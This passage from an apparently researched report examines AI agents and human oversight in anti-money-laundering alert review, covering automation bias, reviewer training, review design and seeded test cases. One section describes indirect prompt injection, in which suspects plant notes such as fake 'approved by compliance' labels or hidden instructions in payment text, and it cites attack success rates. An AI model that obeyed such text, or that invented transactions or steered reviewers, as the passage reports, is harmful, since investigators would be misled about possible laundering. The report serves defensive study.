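Drafting SARs is the task investigators have the most obvious reason to want help with. Before building their system, Naik and colleagues gave case records directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were adequate for simple cases. In complex ones, the models invented interactions and transactions even when instructed not to add anything, and investigators spent so long checking and correcting the drafts that they saved no time. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may invent less.

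Six investigators from a financial technology company then rated drafts from the full system. Naik and colleagues conclude that it saves investigators around 61% of their time, but they did not measure time. They took the investigators' average rating for "efficiency gains", which was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and divided it by 5. That rating is almost exactly the middle of the scale. Under this method, a system that everyone gave the lowest rating would appear to save 20% of their time.

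The paper treats its other ratings in the same way, reporting a completeness rating of 3.52 as a draft that is 70% complete and a rating of 5 for detecting unusual locations as perfect accuracy. The ratings suggest that the investigators found the drafts usable but in need of editing. The ratings can't show how many mistakes the investigators overlooked, because the study didn't compare the drafts with reports written by hand or include drafts with known errors.

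In a thesis experiment, Bagashvili (2025), *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, measured how long bank staff took to do tasks with and without a language-model tool. The participants were 52 of the roughly 60 employees in the anti-money-laundering department of a bank in Georgia. Each did two tasks with the tool and two by hand, and half the group used the tool for the tasks that the other half did by hand. The tasks were reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching for bad news about a company, and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account.

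The tool cut the average task time by about half, from 28.5 minutes by hand to 13.8 minutes. The thesis also reports a significant gain in accuracy, measured by correct identifications and the completeness of the summary. These results are some of the best available evidence that language models help anti-money-laundering staff with research.

The thesis doesn't show that staff can oversee an agent. None of the tasks involved deciding whether an alert deserved a report, and the accuracy measure doesn't show how often staff noticed that the tool was wrong. Two of the four tasks used foreign-language documents, where automatic translation is especially useful. The thesis also describes its design inconsistently, since the abstract refers to separate groups and to five tasks rather than four. The large time saving is compatible with the disappointing first trial by Naik and colleagues if checking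 a short summary against one document is much quicker than checking a long narrative against months of transactions.

### How people use model-written analysis

An agent's narrative would be a safeguard in itself if written reasons helped people recognise bad advice. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Text to Trust* with paid online participants who judged short profiles of people. In one task, 134 participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model that was right 76% of the time. In the other, 150 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the model was right 62% of the time.

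Each participant made 15 judgments, after five practice cases that came with answers. Some saw only the model's recommendation. Others also saw comments by GPT-4 on how each fact in the profile might support the recommendation, shown either all at once or one at a time. The comments made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance in either task.

GPT-4 had no access to the reasoning of the model that gave the advice. The researchers asked it to explain how the facts supported the recommendation, so it argued for wrong recommendations as well as right ones. An agent that drafts a narrative for its own recommendation is in a similar position. These one-sided arguments didn't significantly increase over-reliance, which is mildly reassuring, but with 40 to 61 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had no professional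 experience and typically finished in about eight minutes.

Li and colleagues then built an adaptive version that chose which comments to show. It estimated the best answer by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. It then showed the comments most likely to lead the participant to that answer and stopped when more wouldn't help. They report that participants were significantly more accurate, relied less on wrong advice and saw fewer comments than with other ways of presenting the comments.

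A shorter, better chosen set of reasons may therefore be more useful than a complete one, which would weaken the argument that agents help by being thorough. But the method is a questionable model for oversight, because the software picks an answer and then selects arguments to persuade the reviewer to accept it. When the software picks the wrong answer, the reviewer who is supposed to catch the error sees the best available case for that answer.

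The court study described earlier was more encouraging because the law students caught most of the assistant's errors. However, they were checking documents against fixed requirements and did not have to judge whether anything was suspicious.

### Text written by suspects

Investigators also need to know that a suspect may be able to influence the agent, because bank records contain text that customers write, such as payment references, emails and invoices. A launderer could label a transfer "refund, already reviewed and approved by compliance", or hide instructions to an AI system in an invoice. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A person would probably find such a note odd, but an agent may treat it as information or even as a command. The reviewer might then see only a summary that describes the payment as an approved refund.

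Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Attackers can try repeatedly because sending a small payment with a note costs almost nothing. At 8.5%, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The competition did not test bank investigations, so the rate there could be higher or lower.

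Gabani found no published test of a complete fraud-review system against several kinds of attack. Most of the evidence on investigation agents comes from three systems, including Co-Investigator AI and the FAA Framework. The FAA Framework investigates credit-card fraud in about seven steps per case. Its developers examined 500 investigations for the relevance of the evidence and the logic of the conclusions, which is unusually thorough for this field. As with the other fraud systems Gabani reviewed, the developers gave no clear figures for the time or cost of a decision. They also did not report how the system responds to attacks or at what level of confidence it should hand a case to a person.

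Gabani proposes that developers publish all of these, along with tests of whether the evidence supports the agent's reasons. They would also report reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance separately, because an agent could pass every technical test and still produce files that people approve without checking.

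## Does training make reviewers better at catching AI errors?

Training can make reviewers better at catching AI errors, especially if they practise on cases where the system fails and find out what they missed. Warning them that the system makes mistakes gets them to check more, but there is only weak evidence that this improves their decisions. These findings come from experiments on students, physicians and online workers, not fraud or anti-money-laundering staff.

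| Training | What reviewers learn | What they should then do differently |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | What AI models can do and why they make mistakes | Treat the AI's advice as a claim to check |
| Warnings about a system's errors | That this system can be wrong, and ideally where | Open more of the records before agreeing |
| Practice on failures | What the system's mistakes look like in a case file | Keep checking after a long run of good advice |
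| Instruction in the crime | How launderers and fraudsters operate | Recognise the fact that contradicts the advice |

A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because she doesn't know the model makes such mistakes, because she knows but doesn't check for them, or because she checks but doesn't understand what she sees. Training that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others.

### General AI literacy

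A trial in Pakistan shows that people can take a long course on AI and still follow its bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

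Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If that average covers all six cases and only the altered recommendations did harm, scores on the three affected cases were about 28 points lower. According to the medical publication NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

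The trial shows that physicians can still over-rely on AI a lot after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that tried to show physicians on screen which recommendations might be wrong, which a general course can't do. Its 72 physicians with AI training also judged six cases, three of them with faulty advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Flagging doubtful recommendations seems to help people who already have general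 training, although the traffic light is itself AI advice and can be wrong.

### Warnings about errors

Warning reviewers about AI errors costs much less than putting them through a training course. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment at the University of Graz in which 93 people, most of them students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised.

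One group of participants read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. A third group read instead that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Description only | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
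|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning significantly increased some kinds of checking, but the people who received it didn't choose significantly better applicants. They rated their own decisions more highly, much as explanations made fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any measure in the table.

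Part of the trouble may be that people checked the wrong material. In the second job, they did their extra checking in transcripts of applicants talking to a chatbot, but the planted errors were visible only in the pages on applicants' professional background. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more of the background pages did choose better applicants, but that may only be because careful people do both.

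This suggests that a bank's warning that "the model can make mistakes" is too vague. A warning that the model often misses money mules with long-standing accounts, and that outgoing payments usually reveal them, would at least show reviewers where to look. This is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not test it.

*Check the box!* also summarises a more encouraging flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues. People who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than people who had no such instruction, and better than people who were only prompted to verify. This suggests that knowing why to check may matter too.

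### Practice on cases where the system fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an aid might fail with also letting them experience its failures. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid flagged faults, identified the cause and recommended a repair, and the students could check its output against tank levels and other readings. All of them were warned that the aid might fail and told to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to flag two of ten faults during training. The experimenter gave feedback after each practice unit so that these students would notice what they had missed.

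In the test, the aid announced nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. Each group had about ten people, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p < 0.01).

However, practice with missed faults taught students to watch for missed faults but apparently nothing else. When the aid named the wrong cause for the last fault, 74% of the students followed its advice, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern, in which students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

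An AI-drafted case file can contain false statements, such as wrongly describing a payer as a relative, or omit evidence, such as the account that received the money. Going by these results, practice at spotting false statements won't teach investigators to look for missing evidence, so they need practice at both.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether people who have seen an automated aid make a wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow the next one. The participants were 88 engineering students who had learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. The researchers told them all that the aid was reliable but not perfect. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Then, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure followed it, compared with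 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been correct 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

Of the 11 students who went wrong, six hadn't checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, but four of these seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they saw. A reviewer can complete a checklist and still miss a contradiction, so a log showing that she opened the right records doesn't prove that she checked them.

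*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The spacecraft experiments are consistent with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice made the errors rarer, but two students who had already seen the aid fail still followed it.

### Teaching reviewers where a model is weak

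Seeing a system fail may make people distrust it everywhere, when they need to know where it is weak. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing practice cases that teach this. It assumes that people decide whether to trust the AI by remembering similar cases, and it works as follows:

1. For each past case with a known answer, the method compares how much error to expect from the person and from the AI. If the person's expected error is at least as large, the right lesson is to follow the AI. Otherwise the person should decide for herself.
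2. It draws a boundary around each possible practice case to take in the cases most like it. A wider boundary makes the lesson more general but less reliable, so the method can require that a minimum share of the cases inside have the same right lesson.
3. It estimates how many mistakes the person would make after learning each lesson, picks the case and boundary that would reduce them most, and repeats this until the practice set is full.
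4. The trainee decides each chosen case, learns whether she and the AI were right, sees what the similar cases have in common, and writes down a lesson in her own words.

Suppose investigators have judged 85% of alerts on newly opened student accounts correctly, and the model 70%. For alerts on salary payments, investigators have been right 90% of the time and the model 97%. Training would then use a typical student account to show investigators when to decide for themselves, and a typical salary payment to show them when to follow the model.

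The researchers tested the method on online workers who answered questions about passages of text with an AI's help. About half of those trained correctly worked out where the AI tended to go wrong, and their performance improved. That is a useful result for a short exercise, but the other half didn't learn the main lesson. Telling people the model's accuracy is probably no substitute for training. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect quickly diminished once they had watched the model at work.

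Like learning to defer, the method needs plenty of past cases with known answers, which anti-money-laundering teams mostly lack. If they used earlier investigators' decisions instead, trainees would learn where the model's output differs from those decisions, not where it is wrong. The bank also needs to check the lessons whenever it retrains the model, because the new version may make mistakes on different kinds of cases.

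### Knowledge of the crime, and how juniors acquire it

Knowing that a model is weak on student accounts won't help a reviewer who can't recognise a money mule. Training in how the crime works should teach her to recognise one, but the evidence that such training protects against AI errors is thin. The two spacecraft experiments suggest that it might. In the 2008 experiment, 74% of students followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. In the 2010 experiment, where students had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, about 20% did so, even without having seen the aid fail. The simulator and the schedule had also changed, so the test may not explain the difference.

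Job experience doesn't guarantee this knowledge. In a test by Ogbeide and colleagues, bank employees judged written cases no better than students did.

Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation raises the level of skill people need. When an operator has to take over from an automatic system, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. The same reasoning applies to an investigator who receives only the alerts that a model couldn't settle. But junior investigators learn what normal activity looks like from simple cases. If software closes those cases, they will see fewer ordinary salaries, rents and family transfers to compare an odd payment with.

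*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that AI assistance erodes people's skills without their noticing. It draws partly on aviation, where autopilots improved safety but automation can also make people cross-check information less often. The argument applies to financial crime teams only by analogy, and it does not show how quickly an investigator's skills would fade.

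AI help can also hide a lack of skill from managers. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, those who did worst on their own improved most with AI. A manager who sees only AI-assisted decisions may therefore struggle to tell which juniors could catch a mistake. Having juniors decide some simple alerts before they see the AI's advice would give them practice and show what they can do alone, though it would take up some of the time the software saves.

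### From the simulator to the alert queue

These results are hard to apply mainly because AI errors in alert review are rare and usually stay hidden. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, only about one recommended closure in 87 was wrong. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, having seen a failure helped students mainly when the next one came after a short run of good advice. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had seen a failure followed the next wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who hadn't. After 20, the numbers were 2 and 3, too close to show any protection, although students who had seen a failure still checked slightly more of the readings. An investigator may read far more than 20 correct closure recommendations before the next wrong one, perhaps weeks after her training.

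*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent in a bank is a recommendation to close the case. The article also describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable and they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. Training sessions reproduce few of these conditions.

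Feedback is an even bigger difference. In the 2008 spacecraft experiment, 80% of the students who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed during the test, but only 22% overlooked the second, close to the other group's 18%. They could learn from the first failure because the spacecraft's readings went far out of range. An investigator who wrongly closes a laundering alert sees no sign of the mistake.

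The fraud analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues periodically learn which orders they got wrong in their live work, but for a money-laundering investigator, a training exercise may be one of the few occasions when she finds out that she agreed with a wrong recommendation. A single course in her first month is therefore unlikely to be enough. *Check the box!* also recommends telling users regularly about possible failures, since automation bias tends to occur when a system has long worked without errors.

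Reviewers probably can't supply the missing feedback themselves. Of the 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their answers without reliably recognizing whether it had improved them.

### When warnings cause too much distrust

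Training that makes reviewers suspicious can lead them to reject good advice. When the model is accurate, even a small rise in such rejections can cancel out a large increase in errors caught. The reviewer in the earlier example catches half of a model's 30 errors in 1,000 cases and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If training raises those rates to 80% and 6%, she corrects nine more errors but wrongly overturns nearly ten more correct decisions, so accuracy falls slightly. Whether the training is still worthwhile depends, as before, on how serious each kind of error is.

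The experiments give little sign of harm on this scale. In the 2010 spacecraft study, students' trust dropped sharply after an early failure and stayed below that of students who hadn't seen one. They responded mainly by checking a little more, opening 97% of the relevant readings for correct diagnoses compared with 92%, and they didn't take significantly longer. The recruiters who received the warning in Graz also chose about as many suitable applicants as the others. But participants in both experiments had only a few decisions to make and no backlog. Investigators already dismiss most software alerts, and a course full of examples of AI errors could confirm a low opinion of the software.

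### A practice case with a wrong recommendation to close

In an invented example of a practice case for staff who investigate money laundering, a warehouse worker who earns $2,100 a month receives $2,400, $1,900 and $2,700 from three strangers within six days. The model gives the alert a low score and recommends closing it. According to the drafted file, the customer told the bank in March that he sells used motorcycle parts, the payments are consistent with this, and he has had no earlier alerts. All of these statements are accurate, but he is a money mule working for a 5% commission.

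The reviewer should:

1. Work out what the records would show if the explanation were true. Someone who sells parts buys stock, pays for shipping and keeps most of the sale price.
2. Open the records that the draft doesn't cite. The outgoing payments show that he sent on $2,280, $1,805 and $2,565, each within an hour of receiving the money and all to the same new recipient.
3. Compare the two. He kept exactly 5% of each payment, $350 out of $7,000, and paid nothing for stock or shipping.
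4. Escalate the alert and give these facts as the reason. "The model is unreliable" would not help the colleague who takes over the case.

The trainer should give the answer immediately and fit the feedback to the mistake. If the trainee never opened the outgoing payments, the trainer shows her that the draft explained where the money came from but not where it went. If she opened them but noticed nothing, she can write each incoming amount beside the matching outgoing one. If she noticed the pattern but still believed the story about motorcycle parts, she needs to learn how money mules are paid. She then writes her own lesson, such as "when the draft explains the money coming in, check the money going out".

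Mule accounts make good training cases because victims often complain to their own banks, so some of these cases have an answer that doesn't depend on an earlier investigator's opinion. The set should also include a case that looks much like this one, but in which the customer really does sell parts, buys stock, pays a courier and keeps the proceeds. The recommendation to close that case is right, so a trainee who escalates both has learned to distrust the model without learning to check its recommendations.

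## How should review be organised and checked so that AI errors are caught?

Reviewers tend to accept fewer wrong recommendations when they form their own view first, have enough time and lose nothing by disagreeing. A firm also has to test whether reviewers catch errors, because the figures it already collects, such as how often they agree with the model, don't measure this. Most of the evidence on how to organise review comes from outside financial crime. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, a literature review by Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), notes that few studies examine how anti-money-laundering staff work with AI.

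### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated criminal judgments. In the first, 150 people in Spain, few of them with any legal background, read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave ratings, and its rating in the last case contradicted the statements. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before judging the case, and the other half judged first.

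In the case with the wrong rating, 66% of those who judged before seeing the rating reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. But the people who judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their verdict. After that step, only 43% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

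The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it. Once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, only about 30% of each group got all three of those cases right.

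Early wrong advice therefore distorted people's judgment, but recording a judgment first didn't protect their final decision. Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. In the first experiment 25 of the 150 did, while 67 moved to "medium" instead. An investigator who loses confidence in a correct view this way may escalate the alert if she can, or go along with the model if she can't.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) gives a more encouraging result. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrate to replace, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked to get it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it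 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the other designs.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people using those designs still did worse than people with no AI. People working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those made to think first and 8% for those who saw the wrong suggestion at once. Over all the questions, both groups with AI were right a little over 55% of the time, compared with 42% for people working alone. Participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex.

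*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the idea on 19 professional veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less influenced by it, reporting 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw its flags immediately. But they seemed to ignore the AI more generally, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they did slightly better than the others when the AI was wrong (66% correct versus 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% versus 96%).

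The radiologists who answered first also liked the tool less. They rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the other group, although both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. A bank that introduces this design should expect complaints about delay even if reviews take no longer.

### Time targets

An experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) comes closest to an alert queue with targets. Its 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules. Most had help from an AI that recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. Some had an on-screen clock and a recommended time of 60 seconds per patient.

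| | Advice shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No clock: followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 36% |
| No clock: accuracy score | 77% | 79% |
| No clock: seconds per patient | 76 | 79 |
| Clock: followed wrong or second-best advice | 59% | 44% |
| Clock: accuracy score | 74% | 76% |
| Clock: seconds per patient | 41 | 55 |

When people saw the advice at once, time pressure significantly increased how often they followed bad recommendations. Having them answer before seeing the advice reduced this but took 14 seconds longer. Accuracy hardly differed, so a manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would choose to show the advice at once and wouldn't notice that reviewers had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found some of the same tendency in experts, who gave more weight to the advice and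 less to their own first estimate when under time pressure.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation takes an investigator a long time because she has to read the file first. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, reading the files for all 8,650 alerts that the AI recommended closing would take about 1,440 hours. A bank could instead hide the recommendation on a random tenth of those alerts until the investigator has entered her own decision. That would take about 144 hours, and the alerts in the sample would need a longer time target.

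Mixing the two arrangements may have side effects. In the alien experiment without time pressure, people who got advice on only some patients followed bad advice more often when it appeared immediately. In a related experiment, people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after it was removed, so an investigator used to tight targets may not slow down for the occasional alert that allows more time.

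People who over-relied on bad advice in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. For these people, answering first seemed to raise accuracy on hard questions under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards, so a bank should test it on a small scale before assigning staff to different screens.

### Rewards for checking

Accepting advice may simply be the sensible choice for an investigator if checking it takes effort and brings her no benefit. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. A person who maximises her expected reward accepts the AI's answer if:

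a ≥ h − e ÷ s

Here a is the AI's chance of being right, h is her own chance if she works on the case herself, e is the cost of her effort, and s is her stake (the reward for a correct decision plus the penalty for a wrong one).

Suppose the investigator would be right about 99.5% of those recommended closures if she read them carefully, compared with the model's 98.8%. By this formula, careful reading is worthwhile for her only if what she has at stake is more than about 140 times the effort it takes. If her managers discover the truth about only one decision in ten, that figure rises to about 1,400. This is a strong reason to test reviewers on alerts with known answers, since otherwise they get almost no credit for reading carefully.

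Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept the AI's answer or classify it themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they classified the picture themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus if they classified the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

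| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Same, where people usually do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Same, where the AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve it but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
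| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, including on pictures where relying on it was justified. People could also game the fixed bonus by claiming to have solved a picture and then copying the AI's answer, and some participants said they did this for the money. The 45.4% figure for this is probably too high, because someone who really does solve more pictures will often agree with the AI. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on pictures where people usually do better, but participants put in more mental effort and completed fewer pictures. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but with 60 people per group and such small effects, they could well be due to chance.

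Paying investigators for each override would encourage them to reopen harmless alerts, just as the European bank's counts of closed alerts encourage them to accept recommendations to close. A bonus tied to the model's uncertainty would not help catch recommendations that are confident and wrong. Holstein and colleagues also note that bonuses are hard to use when outcomes appear late or staff have fixed salaries, as in most anti-money-laundering teams. It would be simpler to stop penalising thoroughness, for example by giving investigators extra time whenever they document a reason to look further.

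### Second reviewers and the freedom to escalate

Agudo and colleagues suggest that an auditor or committee should settle disagreements between a person and an AI. In an alert queue, the investigator would record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and a colleague would decide any alerts where the two disagree. This adds little work if disagreements are rare, but it can't catch mistakes that the investigator and the AI both make.

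Having two people review every alert would catch more of the wrong closures. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of the 100 wrong closures, together they catch 84. But a second reviewer who sees that both the model and the first investigator recommended closing an alert has even more reason to skim it, so she should start without seeing either recommendation.

Requiring approval only for overrides could make the problem worse. Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and another person must validate any change an official makes to the estimate. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, even though only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. Nobody has shown that the approval rule causes this, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A bank could avoid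 that incentive by requiring approval for the most consequential decisions, such as closing an alert on a very large transfer, whether or not they follow the model's recommendation.

Investigators also need to be able to escalate without missing their targets. The veterinary radiologists could say when they would want a colleague's opinion. When they had spotted a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's flags from the start wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who answered before seeing them. Seeing a disagreement may prompt people to ask for help, though the numbers are small. Some radiologists never wanted a second opinion, and the more experienced ones wanted fewer, so a bank can't leave second review entirely to the investigator's discretion.

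### Why agreement rates mislead

A disagreement rate of 3.2% could mean that officials defer blindly to the system, or that they check carefully and the system is nearly always right. The same problem arises with the 8,650 recommendations to close, because only 100 of them are wrong and even careful reviewers would rarely disagree.

| Reviewer | Wrong closures caught | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
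| Accepts everything | 0 | 100% |
| Overturns 60 recommendations at random | About 1 | 99.3% |
| Overturns 60 wrong recommendations and no others | 60 | 99.3% |
| Overturns all 100 wrong recommendations and no others | 100 | 98.8% |

The agreement rates of the best possible reviewer and one who reads nothing differ by just over one percentage point. A reviewer who overturns recommendations at random has the same rate as one who catches 60 errors. A manager can't use this rate to tell good reviewers from bad ones, and a manager who treats a high rate as a sign of quality will reward the one who reads nothing.

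It is more informative to measure two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

A reviewer who catches 60 of the wrong closures and needlessly reopens 171 of the 8,550 correct ones has an over-reliance rate of 40% and an under-reliance rate of 2%. These rates determine whether review improves on the model's accuracy. The bank should calculate them separately for recommendations to close and to investigate, because a reviewer may trust one kind far more than the other.

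*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends evaluating the quality of overrides, among other things. Someone could recheck 60 overrides in about ten hours to see whether a reviewer rejects good advice, but this would miss any wrong recommendations the reviewer accepted. Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

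*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with practical tests of oversight. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has been trained and has a button to stop the system, but finding out whether she notices wrong outputs requires testing her on some.

### Seeded cases, parallel review and sampling

Reinvestigating a random sample of closures is a slow way to find the wrong ones. Only one in about 87 is wrong, so finding 50 would take about 4,325 full reviews, or 720 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers have already caught 60 of the 100 errors, only one in about 215 of the remaining closures is wrong, so the method gets slower as reviewers improve.

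A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that managers place in the normal queue without telling the reviewer which one it is. Fifty of them take reviewers about eight hours to read, plus the time to create them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol from science education, establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified version, and introduces one known error. A bank could apply this method by taking an old money-mule case that a victim's complaint confirmed, changing the identifying details, and attaching a plausible recommendation to close it. The protocol also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. If investigators miss the mule in the normal queue but find him when told to look for a mistake, they know enough to catch the error but need a reason to look for it.

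Suppose a team receives 50 seeded wrong closures and catches 30. Its estimated over-reliance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because cases reviewed by the same person aren't fully independent. A sample of this size is enough to show that the team misses many errors, but not to detect a modest improvement. The bank would need about 80 seeded cases before training and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

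The same test is too small to assess individuals reliably. If ten investigators each receive five of the 50 cases, someone who catches three of her five could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 23% and 88%, so a ranking of staff based on such results would mostly reflect luck.

Seeded cases in which the AI wrongly recommends closure measure only over-reliance. To measure under-reliance, the bank also has to include cases where the recommendation is right. Because the bank chooses the errors, seeded cases can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

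A seeded test also can't show whether the AI caused the errors, because an investigator might have missed the same mule without any advice. Banks can check this with blind parallel review, in which another investigator reviews the same case without seeing the AI's score, recommendation or draft. If investigators catch 60% of the seeded cases with the AI's advice and 85% without it, the advice is making them miss a quarter of the seeded cases. The bank should decide at random who sees the advice, since otherwise the more careful investigators might all end up in one group.

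Recording a single person's answers before and after the advice gives similar information. Researchers call this the judge-advisor design, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that comparing the two answers gives several measures of reliance. The design shows how often advice changes a right answer to a wrong one, but not what an investigator would have done if she had seen the advice first, as she normally does.

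Auto-closed alerts need random sampling because no investigator sees them. If the model had closed all 8,650 alerts automatically, a random sample of 300 would take 50 hours to investigate and would contain three or four wrong closures on average. If the investigators found three, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 18 and 250 wrong closures overall. This estimate is imprecise, but random sampling, unlike seeding, can uncover errors that nobody expected. The bank can add checks on risky groups, such as new accounts, as long as it doesn't treat their error rate as the rate for all closures.

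### When nobody knows the right answer

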